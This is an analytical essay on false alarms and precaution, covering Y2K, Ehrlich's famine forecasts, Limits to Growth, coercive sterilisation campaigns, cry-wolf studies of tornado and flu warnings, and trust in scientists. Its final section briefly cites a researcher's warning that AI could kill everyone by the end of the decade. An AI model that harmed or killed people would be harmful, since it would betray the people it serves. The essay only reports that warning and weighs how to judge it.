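Three Mile Island frightened people after a reactor had failed. Experts can also raise the alarm about a disaster years ahead, so that governments respond to a forecast instead of an event. In the 1990s computer specialists warned that machines everywhere might fail on 1 January 2000. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich warned of famines that would kill hundreds of millions. Neither disaster happened. *Time to speak up against the doom merchants*, an opinion piece in Times Higher Education, dismisses both warnings as scares, but calls the computer one fundamentally different because it had a deadline. Engineers also spent years repairing computers before 2000, which may be why that disaster did not happen, whereas the famines did not happen for reasons that had little to do with the harshest measures governments took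 against population growth.

### The missing century

Computer storage was expensive in the 1960s, so programmers wrote years with two digits. Their programs worked out ages and periods by subtraction. In 1999 a program would calculate the age of someone born in 1960 as 99 − 60 = 39. In 2000 the calculation became 0 − 60 = −60, and a program that dropped the minus sign would give a 40-year-old's age as 60.

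Some of these mistakes happened well before 2000. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, describes Mary Bandar of Winona, Minnesota, who in 1992 received an invitation to join a class for four-year-olds. She was 104, but her birth year was recorded as "88", and 92 − 88 = 4. Comparing dates also went wrong because 00 is smaller than 99, so a bank card that expired in 2000 could look as if it had expired in 1900.

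The safest repair was to store every year as four digits in every program and file that shared the date. A cheaper repair, called windowing, kept two digits and added a rule, such as reading 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and anything higher as the 1900s. Windowing only postponed the problem, and connected systems had to use the same rule. Most software faults affect one system at a time, but this one could affect a bank, its suppliers and its electricity company on the same night.

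### What experts predicted

Edward Yardeni, the chief economist at Deutsche Bank Securities, made the most quoted forecast. He had put the chance of a recession like that of 1973–74 at 60%. In 1998 he raised his estimate of the chance of a serious recession to 70%, according to American Banker's *Deutsche Bank Economist Sees 70% Chance Year-2000 Glitch Will Cause* (1998). Speakers at a forum reported by Stanford University doubted there would be a recession but would not rule one out. An analyst quoted by Computerworld expected $1.1 trillion of damage worldwide. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired a special Senate committee on the problem, admitted in June 1998 that he didn't know whether to expect a "bump in the road" or a devastating recession, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* (1999).

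Some engineers were much calmer. In July 1998, Ross Anderson, a computer security specialist at Cambridge, told his university that the chance of serious national disruption in Britain was about 5%. He put the chance of lesser but significant disruption at 15%, and of trouble caused indirectly by failures abroad at 60%. That left a 20% chance of no measurable damage to the economy.

Much of the fear concerned chips embedded in equipment such as lifts, pumps and factory controllers, which engineers could not easily inspect. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, reports that experts in late 1998 and early 1999 expected 2–3% of these chips to fail. Testing in the last quarter of 1999 pointed to a rate of 0.001%. Thomas cites an estimate of 7 billion embedded systems worldwide in 1996, so the earlier rate would have meant at least 140 million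 failures and the later one about 70,000.

### What people spent

*The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell, 1999), written for the US Commerce Department, contains the best-known estimate of Y2K's cost, about $100 billion between 1995 and 2001. That was $365 per citizen, according to Government Executive's *Y2K costs government, businesses $100 billion* (1999). The Senate committee collected several other estimates.

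| Who made the estimate | What it covers | US$ billion |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | United States | 100 |
| International Data Corporation (IDC) | United States | 134 |
| Gartner Group | United States | 150–225 |
| IDC | World | 320 |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | World | 500 |

These totals are rough. Even the Commerce Department's figure varies between sources, and the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Is Putting Y2K Behind It, Commerce Dept. Says* gives it as $114 billion. Some of the money also went on new computers that firms would have bought later anyway. If a firm spends $1 million three years early and could have earned 6% a year on it, the early purchase costs it about $160,000, not $1 million.

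Barton reported in New Zealand that, after the event, IDC claimed hype had led to $70 billion of wasted spending worldwide. That is about a fifth of IDC's own figure for total worldwide spending, so even this critic did not call most of the spending a waste.

Whether spending $100 billion was reasonable in advance depends on which expert one believed. Yardeni estimated that a repeat of the 1973–74 recession would cut American output by about $300 billion, so spending $100 billion to prevent it would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of such a recession by more than about 33 percentage points. Someone who accepted Yardeni's 70% chance of recession could justify that. Someone who accepted Anderson's 5% chance of serious disruption could justify it only if the spending would avoid a loss of more than $2 trillion.

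### What failed

The Senate committee counted hundreds of reported problems, none of which caused serious disruption. About $50 million in payments from Medicare, the American health insurance scheme for older people, arrived a day late. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down. Thomas also reports that a video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250 for renting a film for a hundred years.

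The committee could not verify each incident on its list or show that the date change had caused it. One was a half-hour power cut in Nevada, which could have been unrelated. Accounts of more serious incidents also differ. Thomas repeats a report of 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns in four countries, including the United States, while the committee describes only minor faults in non-safety systems at seven US nuclear plants.

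The worst harm came from a laboratory computer system used by nine British hospitals, which began miscalculating the ages of pregnant women in January 2000. More than 150 women received wrong results from Down's syndrome screening, and some at high risk were told they needed no further tests. The error went unnoticed until a health visitor saw an unusual number of affected babies.

Some failures came from the precautions. A faulty repair left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. A bank in the Philippines closed for a holiday to stop mass withdrawals. Anderson worried that the British government might activate an old civil-defence scheme that could cut off ordinary telephones and keep lines open for officials. He thought switching it on at midnight would have convinced people that the doomsayers were right.

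### The case that it was an overreaction

The Australian economist John Quiggin publicly doubted the danger before 2000. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) argues that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted. He accepts that organisations needed to check in advance any systems they could not do without, even briefly. For nearly everything else he recommends "fix on failure", which means repairing faults only after they appear.

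His main evidence is that countries and organisations that did little to prepare still avoided the predicted failures. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. Much of Eastern Europe almost ignored the problem, and many small firms and schools in English-speaking countries made no preparations. Official and private bodies warned travellers to avoid Italy and Germany, but the failures they feared did not occur there, and small businesses reopened in January with few problems.

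Quiggin also argues that people could have known this in advance. Many organisations had started their 2000 financial year during 1999 without trouble. A device that depended critically on the date would already have failed when somebody changed its battery. Gartner had predicted that 35% of failures would come in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Nobody reported a critical failure in 1999, so he concludes that the best estimate for 2000 was zero.

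That last inference is too strong. The quiet year was good evidence against mass failure in 2000 but weak evidence against one or two critical failures, and a single one could have taken down a national power grid. Suppose critical failures occur independently, and twice as many were expected in 2000 as in 1999. If two were expected in 2000, the chance of none in 1999 would be 37%. If six were expected, it would be 5%.

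The timing also limits how much people could have saved. American spending had already peaked in 1998, before this evidence began to appear. According to the Los Angeles Times, Americans spent $29 billion in 1999, about a quarter of the $114 billion total. If every American firm had stopped on 1 January 1999, they would have saved that $29 billion plus whatever they spent afterwards.

Quiggin argues that managers spent the money to avoid blame. A manager who waited to fix systems until they failed would gain little if this worked but might be sued if anything broke, while one who overspent could always credit the spending for the quiet New Year. Quiggin thinks the fear of lawsuits helps explain why the alarm was strongest in English-speaking countries. That fear may also help explain why the governments and companies that acted early on Y2K routinely opposed similar precautions for the environment,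 a puzzle that Phillimore and Davison raise in *A precautionary tale*.

### The replies

Defenders of the spending answer that less-prepared countries had less to lose. Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's Y2K commission, said that countries such as Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam depended much less on technology. That is plausible for poor countries with few computers, but Quiggin calls the argument absurd for Italy, and points out that the old mainframes in less advanced countries should have been the most vulnerable machines.

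However, Italy did more than Quiggin suggests, and it is a poor example of a country that did nothing. Thomas quotes figures from the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations had helped to set up. In 1999 Italians spent $2.5 billion, or about $97 per telephone line, which was half the $195 spent in the United States. The gap over the whole decade was probably wider, because Americans had started earlier.

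Late starters also used other people's work. Thomas says the cost of repairing a line of code fell from $1–2 in 1996 to a few cents as automatic tools improved. Suppliers that had corrected a product for American customers could send the same correction to Italy. Quiggin asks why Australia didn't wait for these fixes too. Waiting might have been sensible for one medium-sized country, but if every country had waited, nobody would have developed the tools.

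The Senate committee adds that many organisations abroad turned back their clocks, switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on duty to repair faults as they appeared. It also says that problems went unreported. On an official international website, 32 countries reported no incidents, although reliable news services had described several in those countries. Bennett told the Senate that people overseas had been embarrassed to admit their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. But if staff could repair so many faults before anyone outside noticed, waiting to fix systems until they failed was often good enough.

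The engineers' strongest evidence is the faults they found before the deadline. In 1998 the operators of a Swedish nuclear reactor set its computers forward to 1 January 2000, and the computers shut the reactor down. When Chrysler did the same at a car plant, the security system let nobody in or out. The oil company BP told its consultants that an error it found on its platforms justified its entire Y2K programme. Thomas, who led the Y2K services of the consultancy Deloitte, had a professional interest in the work, but he concedes that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat.

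A list of alarming discoveries doesn't show how common the faults were. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. About 10% used dates, and 4% of those, or roughly three controllers, had a fault. The faults would have forced Kraft to stop the production lines those controllers ran, so they were worth finding, but a firm with less critical equipment could reasonably have waited.

### Evidence that could settle it

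The quiet New Year of 2000 illustrates the preparedness paradox. It does not show whether the repairs worked or the threat was exaggerated, because either would explain the lack of disruption. In the BBC's *How the UK coped with the millennium bug 15 years ago*, one participant remembered "a job well done", while another likened that claim to a north London tiger-repellent salesman's boast that no customer has met a tiger.

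Evidence gathered before the outcome was known is more useful. Anderson (1999) published *The Millennium Bug* three weeks before 1 January 2000. It describes an inventory of the systems in Cambridge University's 150 or so departments, institutes and colleges, which included clinics, laboratories and what amounted to hotels. The university had replaced some equipment, such as alarms and door locks, but none of the faults it found would have seriously disrupted its work if left until January.

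Anderson's survey supports Quiggin's argument about small and medium-sized organisations, but it is less informative about banks and power companies, on which Cambridge depended. The university was also safe partly because suppliers had already patched its most expensive machines.

A better test would compare similar organisations that used the same equipment but prepared differently. Anderson knew of one water company spending £30 million and a similar one spending about a hundredth as much. An investigator could have asked both for their fault records and tested the unrepaired machines with their clocks set forward. Governments did not commission such a study. Quiggin notes that Australia's official report was 17 pages long and contained no cost-benefit analysis. The Senate committee judged that the spending had been justified, but it had been urging people to spend the money for nearly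 two years.

On the available evidence, repairing the central systems of banks, hospitals and utilities was a reasonable precaution. The Down's syndrome error also shows a limit of waiting for systems to fail before fixing them, since staff can't repair a fault they haven't noticed. Checking ordinary office equipment and pressing small firms to prepare look like overreactions. Quiggin reaches a similar conclusion in *Y2K*, written 25 years later. In the comments below it, he agrees with programmers that the work mattered for critical systems and complains about the time and money everyone else had to spend.

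### A forecast of famine

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, published *The Population Bomb* in May 1968. He opened it by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over, and that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Later editions changed the period to the 1970s and 1980s. The book also contained imagined futures that Ehrlich presented as possibilities, but he stated the opening prediction outright and specified when it would happen.

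The famines of the 1970s killed a few million people, most of them in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia. War or government policy was usually a major cause. The economist Amartya Sen found that Bangladesh had more food per person in the famine year of 1974 than in the years around it. Labourers starved because they lost their wages while rice prices rose. Ehrlich later argued that hunger and related diseases had killed hundreds of millions of people since 1968. Chronic hunger has killed far more people than famine, but the undernourished share of people in developing countries fell from about a third around 1970 to about one in eight by 2015.

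Food production grew faster than population because plant breeders had developed short, sturdy wheat and rice that could carry heavier heads of grain when farmers added fertiliser and water. India harvested about 12 million tonnes of wheat in 1965 and 20 million in 1970, a rise of about two-thirds, while its population grew by about an eighth. Worldwide, a hectare of cereals now yields roughly three times as much as in the early 1960s.

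Ehrlich could have known some of this. Indian farmers brought in a record wheat harvest of more than 16 million tonnes in the spring his book appeared. But the harvest followed two droughts, so a cautious reader could have attributed much of the increase to better rain. In 1968 it was reasonable to fear famine and to pay for crop research and food aid, but not to be certain that both would fail.

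Birth rates also fell, from about five children per woman in 1968 to about 2.3 by the early 2020s. More children survived, more girls went to school, and contraception became easier to get. The world's population still more than doubled, from 3.5 billion to over 8 billion. Ehrlich correctly predicted enormous growth but was mistaken about its consequences.

### Scenarios mistaken for dates

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) reported results from World3, a computer model that linked population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built the model and ran it a dozen times with different assumptions. They wrote the report for the Club of Rome, a group of business leaders, officials and scientists.

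In the "standard run", society carried on as before, and industry and then population declined well before 2100 as resources became too expensive to extract. When the team doubled the available resources, pollution caused the collapse instead. In other runs, people limited births and industrial growth early enough for the world to remain stable. The book concluded that growth would probably end within a hundred years if trends did not change, but presented its curves as tendencies rather than exact forecasts.

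Critics often say that *The Limits to Growth* predicted the world would run out of gold by 1981 and oil by 1992. Those dates come from a table of how long known reserves would last. If reserves would last *s* years at the current rate of use, and use grows at a yearly rate *r*, they last ln(1 + *rs*) / *r* years.

| Resource | Growth in use per year | Years left at constant use | Years left if use keeps growing | The same with five times the reserves |
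|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 4.1% | 11 | 9 | 29 |
| Oil | 3.9% | 31 | 20 | 50 |
| Copper | 4.6% | 36 | 21 | 48 |

The table was meant to show how little time new discoveries add while use keeps growing. Five times as much oil lasts only thirty years longer. People who read the fourth column as a forecast overlook the fifth. Even the more generous dates have now passed without supplies running out, because companies found more reserves and oil use grew more slowly after prices rose in the 1970s. The model had the same weakness. In 1973 researchers at the University of Sussex showed that collapse in World3 could be postponed indefinitely if technology steadily improved the supply of resources and the control of pollution.

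Recent comparisons with data have been more favourable to the model. In 2021 the analyst Gaya Herrington compared four scenarios with figures on population, food, industry, pollution and other measures. The data best matched the run with doubled resources, which ends in collapse, and one with rapid technological progress, which ends in a milder decline. They matched the stable world least well. In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and colleagues refitted the model to newer data and again found a collapse, with higher and somewhat later peaks.

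These results show that World3 described half a century of growth fairly well. They provide much less evidence about the decline, because the scenarios stay close together until about the present and separate afterwards.

### A bet on five metals

The economist Julian Simon thought that shortages would raise prices and so encourage people to find more of a resource, use less of it or replace it. In 1980 he offered to bet that raw materials would become cheaper. Ehrlich and two colleagues accepted and chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. The bet covered $200 worth of each metal, or $1,000 in total. If the same quantities cost more in September 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay it.

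Tin fell from $8.72 a pound to $3.88. Consumer prices rose by about 58% over the decade, so the tin bought for $200 was worth only about $56 in 1980 money. Chromium fell from $3.90 to $3.70, so its share was worth about $120. All five metals became cheaper after inflation. Together they were worth $423.93, and Ehrlich posted a cheque for $576.07.

Simon was lucky with the dates of the bet. Metal prices were high in 1980 after a decade of shortages, a recession soon cut demand, and an international cartel that had propped up the price of tin collapsed in 1985. Economists later calculated who would have won the bet in every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008, and found that Ehrlich would have won in more than 60% of them.

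That doesn't mean metals became steadily scarcer. If a price rises by 10% in six decades of a century and falls by 30% in the other four, someone who bets on a rise every decade wins six times out of ten but is wrong about the century as a whole, because the price ends up 57% lower. Metal prices also have little to do with famine, since people can go hungry even when metals are cheap.

### From forecast to coercion

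In April 1974 Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state and national security adviser, ordered a study of what population growth meant for American security. Officials finished the study, National Security Study Memorandum 200, that December. It named 13 countries of special concern, including India, Nigeria and Mexico, and warned that crowding and unrest could interrupt America's supply of minerals. President Ford adopted it as the basis of policy in 1975, and it stayed secret until 1989.

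In securitisation terms, officials presented population growth as a threat to the United States, and the audience they had to persuade was a handful of other officials. They mostly recommended ordinary aid, such as money for voluntary family planning and girls' education. But they also recorded in the memorandum a view that compulsory programmes might be needed, and asked whether Americans would accept food rationing to help people who did not limit their population growth. Ehrlich had gone further in 1968, proposing to cut off food aid to countries he considered hopeless. He also wrote that the United States should have helped India sterilise every father of three or more children.

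India came close to doing this itself. In June 1975 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency, suspended civil liberties and jailed opponents. Her son Sanjay made sterilisation a personal campaign. Officials gave teachers and clerks quotas of people to bring in and withheld pay from those who fell short. Some people could not get loans, licences or ration cards without a sterilisation certificate, and police rounded up men in some villages. Doctors sterilised about 8.3 million people in the year to March 1977, three times as many as the year before. An official inquiry later received reports of more than 1,700 deaths.

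The Emergency began after a court ruled against Gandhi's election, not because of foreign forecasts, and India had run a family planning programme since 1952. But alarm about population growth made the sterilisation campaign respectable, and the president of the World Bank praised the government's determination during a visit in 1976. Voters removed Gandhi in March 1977, and sterilisations fell to under a million the next year. India's fertility rate kept falling without that level of force and is now about two children per woman.

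In China the link to *The Limits to Growth* is more direct. *Just One Child* (2008), by the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, traces it to Song Jian, a scientist who designed missile guidance systems. On a visit to Europe in 1978, Song met control engineers who had applied their mathematics to population. His team in Beijing then used military computers to project China's population a century ahead. They calculated that it would pass 4 billion by 2080 if women kept having three children each, but would drop below 400 million if they soon had only one.

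The mathematics was correct. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself, so at three children each generation is about 1.4 times the size of the last, and four generations multiply it by about four. The weakness was the assumption that the birth rate would not fall unless the state forced it down. Chinese women had nearly six children each in 1970 and fewer than three by 1979, before the one-child policy began. The government's campaign for later marriage and smaller families, itself often heavy-handed, caused part of that fall.

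Greenhalgh argues that Song's precise-looking curves persuaded leaders who distrusted social scientists after the Cultural Revolution. Other scholars think she overstates his influence, because some provinces were already promoting one child per family in 1979. His projections may have made leaders more committed to a policy they were already close to adopting.

The government announced the policy nationally in 1980. In 1983 alone, doctors sterilised more than 20 million people, many of them under pressure. Officials later claimed that birth control had prevented 400 million births, but that figure counts from the early 1970s, so it includes the fall in fertility before the policy. From 1985, Yicheng, a rural county in Shanxi province, let couples have two children if they married late and spaced the births. Its population grew by about 21% between 1982 and 2000, slightly less than the country's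 25%. Migration could explain some of the gap, but Yicheng's growth is hard to reconcile with the claim that only a one-child limit could have worked.

Both campaigns meet the definition of an overreaction. Thailand and South Korea had already cut their birth rates sharply in the 1970s, mainly by making contraception easy to get, so the Indian and Chinese governments could see a less harmful way to lower theirs.

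### Warnings of too few people

China ended the one-child policy in 2016, and its population began to shrink in 2022. The United Nations projected in 2024 that the world's population would peak in the 2080s at about 10.3 billion. People who fear a decline often begin by citing Ehrlich's mistake. Elon Musk, who calls falling birth rates one of the greatest dangers to civilisation, has blamed *The Population Bomb*. The economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso discuss the earlier alarm in *After the Spike* (2025), where they argue for a stable population and reject coercion.

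Ehrlich's failure does not show that the opposite forecast is right. At 1.5 children per woman, each generation is nearly 30% smaller than the last, but that calculation extends a current birth rate for a century, as Song's did. The newer forecasters have a better reason to expect the rate to last. Spears and Geruso report that none of the more than two dozen countries where lifetime births fell below 1.9 per woman has returned to the replacement level.

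Governments have also used force to raise birth rates. Romania banned most abortions in 1966, and the birth rate nearly doubled within a year, from 1.9 children per woman to 3.7. By the early 1970s it had fallen most of the way back as women found illegal alternatives. Thousands of women died from unsafe abortions before the ban ended in 1989.

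## Whether false alarms cost experts their credibility

Critics still bring up Paul Ehrlich's failed forecast of famines, made more than fifty years ago, when scientists warn about other dangers. Many people conclude that failed warnings destroy trust in experts. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to a warning because earlier ones seemed false.

If the effect is real, a false alarm does harm beyond the cost of the unnecessary precaution. In the earlier example, a precaution that costs 1 and averts a loss of 20 is worthwhile when the probability of danger exceeds 5%. If each false alarm also does damage worth 0.5 by making people ignore later warnings, that threshold rises to about 7%. If the damage is worth 5, the threshold rises to 24%.

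### Electric shocks and icy roads

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described early laboratory work on false alarms in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers to expect a painful electric shock, called it off, and then threatened them again. Their heart rate and skin responses showed less fear the second time. But fear is a poor measure of whether people will take precautions, since they can take shelter from a threat without feeling afraid.

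*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) measured decisions instead. In it, 354 students played the role of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so salting saved money on average when the chance of a freeze was above 20%. Some students also received advice on when to salt.

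Even good advice on when to salt roads produces many false alarms. In the group with the normal false-alarm rate, 29 of the 45 recommendations to salt were false alarms (64%). In a second group, 38 of 56 were false alarms (68%). The second group followed the advice less often, trusted it less and earned less than the first (Society for Risk Analysis, *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, 2015). LeClerc and Joslyn called the effect moderate.

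If both groups faced the same nights, following the 11 extra recommendations cost $11,000 and saved $10,000 by catching two more freezes. The net loss was only $1,000, but the extra recommendations made students less willing to follow the advice as a whole. Slightly fewer false alarms than normal, however, did not significantly improve compliance. Very low false-alarm rates made decisions worse, presumably because advice with so few false alarms misses more freezes.

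Telling students the probability of a freeze improved both their compliance with advice and their decisions more than reducing false alarms did. After a mild night, the advice to salt the roads seems wrong, but a forecast of a 30% chance of ice does not. The probability also helps people understand why a justified warning often turns out to be unnecessary.

In an experiment reported in *Weathering Climate Change*, farmers also trusted forecasts less after false alarms. They then did worse in later rounds of a game played for money and offered to pay less for a real forecasting service. Trusting an inaccurate forecast less is sensible, but their worse results in the game suggest that some overcorrected.

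### Tornado warnings

Weather forecasters issue enough warnings for researchers to test the effect outside the laboratory. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warning. After a tornado killed about 160 people in Joplin, Missouri, in May 2011, a local nurse told Davies (2011), a meteorologist, that people heard sirens all the time and found it "hard to take them seriously".

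Statistical evidence supports her view. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Where the local share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a tornado was expected to kill 12–29% more people and injure 14–32% more, after adjusting for other differences. These figures can't show whether people ignored the warnings. Tornadoes hidden by rain or darkness, for example, may be harder both to forecast and to escape.

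For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed people within a month of a severe storm. Respondents in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have done anything to protect themselves, but they didn't seem to know the local rate. About 65% rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 out of 10, although most areas had a rate above 50%. A county's actual rate did not predict residents' ratings once other factors were taken into account.

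Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect*, ran four online surveys with 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States. The local false-alarm rate for tornado warnings did not predict whether people had acted on a warning. Respondents also underestimated that rate, putting it at 39% on average when the average for their counties was about 87%.

The two studies can be compared by the odds of acting, or the number of people who acted divided by the number who did not. The figures below are approximations from the published coefficients and significance levels.

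| Survey | Change in odds of acting if the local false-alarm rate is 10 points higher | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Trainor and colleagues | −18% | −28% to −7% |
| Lim and colleagues, surveys 1 and 2 | +6% | −3% to +15% |
| Lim and colleagues, surveys 3 and 4 | +3% | −6% to +13% |

If half the people in a county would otherwise act, an 18% fall in the odds reduces that share to 45%. The ranges from the two studies don't overlap, so chance alone probably doesn't explain their disagreement.

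One likely reason is that Trainor and colleagues surveyed counties across the country, while Lim and colleagues surveyed a region where nearly every warning is a false alarm. About 30% of Lim and colleagues' respondents lived in counties where no warning in five years had been followed by a confirmed tornado. People may respond less as the false alarm rate rises from 50% to 75% but hardly change their response between 85% and 100%. Much of the difference in false alarm rates between southeastern counties was also due to chance. If a county issued twelve warnings, each with an 88% chance of being false, there would be a 22% chance that all twelve were false.

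The studies also differed in timing. Trainor and colleagues asked about a specific recent storm and used false-alarm rates from the three years ending in the year of that storm. Lim and colleagues asked people in 2016 about a tornado they remembered and used rates from 2011 to 2016, so some of the false alarms they counted may have come after the tornado.

It is still unclear how the false alarm rate could change what people do when they can't report what it is. They may learn from experience without being able to put a number on it, as drivers learn which junctions are slow. Or counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way that makes people less likely to shelter. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

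Lim and colleagues found that people who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted on a tornado warning. This doesn't mean that false alarms encourage people to take shelter, because those who pay attention to warnings and act on them have more reason to notice when no tornado comes.

People also judge false alarms by whether the warning was reasonable. When Trainor and colleagues asked what a false alarm was, 41% described a justified warning of something that then didn't happen, and 35% described a warning given for no good reason. In the southeastern surveys, respondents said they felt more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during the original warning. About 58% said false alarms made them more likely to listen to future warnings, though 44% said they became more critical. Respondents were predicting their own behaviour, and their predictions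 may be too flattering.

The evidence therefore supports a modest cry-wolf effect in some settings, but does not show that people stop listening altogether. Lim and colleagues list LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment among studies that found no effect, but the experiment found none only when false alarms were slightly reduced. Forecasters also can't solve the problem by warning less often. Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms and the length of advance warning had effects of about the same size on casualties, so reducing false alarms at the expense of advance warning, or the reverse, would not save lives.

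### Two influenza campaigns

Some warnings require more of the public than half an hour in a cellar during a tornado. In February 1976 a soldier died of influenza at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and tests identified a virus related to the one blamed for the 1918 pandemic. On 24 March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole American population. The virus never spread beyond the base.

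Vaccinations began in October. Within ten weeks more than 40 million people had been vaccinated, and doctors were reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is usually temporary but sometimes fatal. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated. The government stopped the programme in December, and David Sencer, the head of the CDC, soon lost his job.

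The new health secretary asked two Harvard academics, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, to find out what had gone wrong. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), they criticised officials for being too confident in thin evidence and paying too little attention to their institutions' long-term credibility. Scientific advisers recalled private estimates of the chance of a pandemic ranging from about 2% to 20%, but the public heard no such number. Officials had also treated making the vaccine and giving it to people as a single decision.

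Given those odds and the memory of 1918, making the vaccine was a sensible precaution. Sencer argued that influenza could spread faster than officials could distribute stored doses, which was a serious reason not to wait. But by October the virus had been absent for months, even through the southern hemisphere's winter, so injecting healthy people then looks like an overreaction.

The effect on trust is hard to find. Since 1973, the research organisation NORC has asked Americans in its General Social Survey how much confidence they have in the people running various institutions. The share with "a great deal" of confidence in medicine was about 54% in spring 1976 and 51% a year later. It fell to 46% in 1978, then rose to 52% in 1980. The programme may have caused a temporary loss of trust, but the share had changed by similar amounts before the programme began.

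In 2009 a new swine flu virus spread around the world, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic that June. Most cases were mild, and several governments were left with millions of unused vaccine doses. In 2010 an investigation in the medical journal *BMJ* reported that some scientists who had helped write WHO's pandemic guidance had been paid by drug companies, and that WHO had not disclosed these ties. WHO had also kept the names of its emergency committee members secret. This secrecy runs counter to later advice to agencies, in a briefing note by the UCL Warning Research Centre (2023), that openness can reduce scepticism about false alarms.

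Fineberg later chaired the official review of WHO's response. The review's 2011 report found no evidence of commercial influence on the decisions but criticised the secrecy. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, and researchers later estimated the true toll in the first year at 150,000 to 575,000, so calling the warning a false alarm also goes too far.

France has the clearest before-and-after figures. Peretti-Watel and colleagues (2013) reported that the share of French adults with an unfavourable view of vaccination rose from 8.5% in 2005 to 38.2% in 2010. Among people whom health authorities advised to have the seasonal flu vaccine, uptake fell from about 60% in the winter of 2009–10 to about 52% a year later, and kept falling.

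In England, however, uptake of the winter vaccine among people over 65 was 74% before the pandemic, 72% during it and 73% the winter after. Both countries had received the same warning from WHO. France had bought enough vaccine for most of its population and set up special vaccination centres that bypassed family doctors, but only about 8% of people used them. The French loss of trust therefore probably had more to do with how the government ran its campaign than with the warning. Other causes may also have contributed in the five years between the 2005 and 2010 surveys.

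### Fifty years of confidence in scientists

The General Social Survey shows no lasting fall in Americans' trust in science after the population forecasts or the Year 2000 problem, where we would expect to see one if failed forecasts destroyed trust in science generally. The share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in the scientific community was 37% in 1973, when Ehrlich's famines were supposed to be under way. It stayed close to 40% for the next four decades, as it became clear that the famines would not happen.

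The survey began too late to show what people thought before *The Population Bomb*. Harris polls recorded a large fall in confidence in most American institutions between 1966 and the early 1970s, before anyone could have known that the famine forecasts would fail.

The survey dates fit the Year 2000 problem better. Confidence in the scientific community was about 40% in 1998 and 41% in spring 2000, a few months after the quiet New Year. The margin of error for the change is about four points, so a small loss of trust could have gone unnoticed. People may also have blamed consultants and software companies instead of scientists.

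No known study isolates the effect of either forecast on trust. Doing so would require measurements of trust from before and after the forecast failed, and a comparison group that had never heard the warning.

The largest recent fall in Americans' trust in scientists followed a real danger, the COVID-19 pandemic, which had killed more than a million Americans by October 2023. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87% in April 2020, early in the pandemic, to 73% in October 2023. It recovered slightly to 76% in 2024, when 88% of Democrats but only 66% of Republicans expressed such confidence. Arguments over lockdowns, masks and vaccines more likely explain the fall than a false alarm does.

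Low trust in scientists is also less common than talk of a crisis suggests. Cologna and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 72,000 people in 68 countries and found that trust averaged 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. India, where fear of overpopulation had helped to justify mass sterilisation, had one of the highest scores. But the survey covered each country only once, so it can't show whether trust had fallen.

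A forecaster can lose credibility without reducing trust in science as a whole. Sencer lost his job over a pandemic that did not happen. But in 1990, the year Ehrlich lost his bet with Simon, he won both a MacArthur fellowship and the Crafoord Prize, a leading award in ecology. His fellow scientists were honouring his research on butterflies and ecosystems, and evidently did not think his famine forecast outweighed it.

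### Old failures as an argument against new warnings

Even if a failed forecast does little damage to general trust, people can cite it against later forecasters. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) compared his warning with Ehrlich's 1970 forecast of 100–200 million deaths from starvation a year. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) similarly listed predictions about nuclear war, pollution and overpopulation, though it accepted that each prediction should be judged on its own reasoning.

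A long record of failed warnings is some evidence against the next one. Suppose ten forecasters each correctly said that a different catastrophe had a 10% chance of happening. There would be a 35% chance that none of the ten happened, so ten failed warnings would not discredit the forecasters. With thirty such warnings, that chance falls to 4%, so if none of the catastrophes happened, a sceptic would have good reason to think the forecasters were exaggerating.

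Judging experts by their past warnings works only if the list of warnings is complete. Critics who collect famous failures leave out warnings that proved correct, such as the engineer's warning before Three Mile Island or the calculation that a 15-metre wave could hit Fukushima. Lists of extinction warnings can't include any that came true, because nobody would be left to record them. This doesn't excuse Ehrlich's failed predictions of famine, since many people would have survived the famines to record them.

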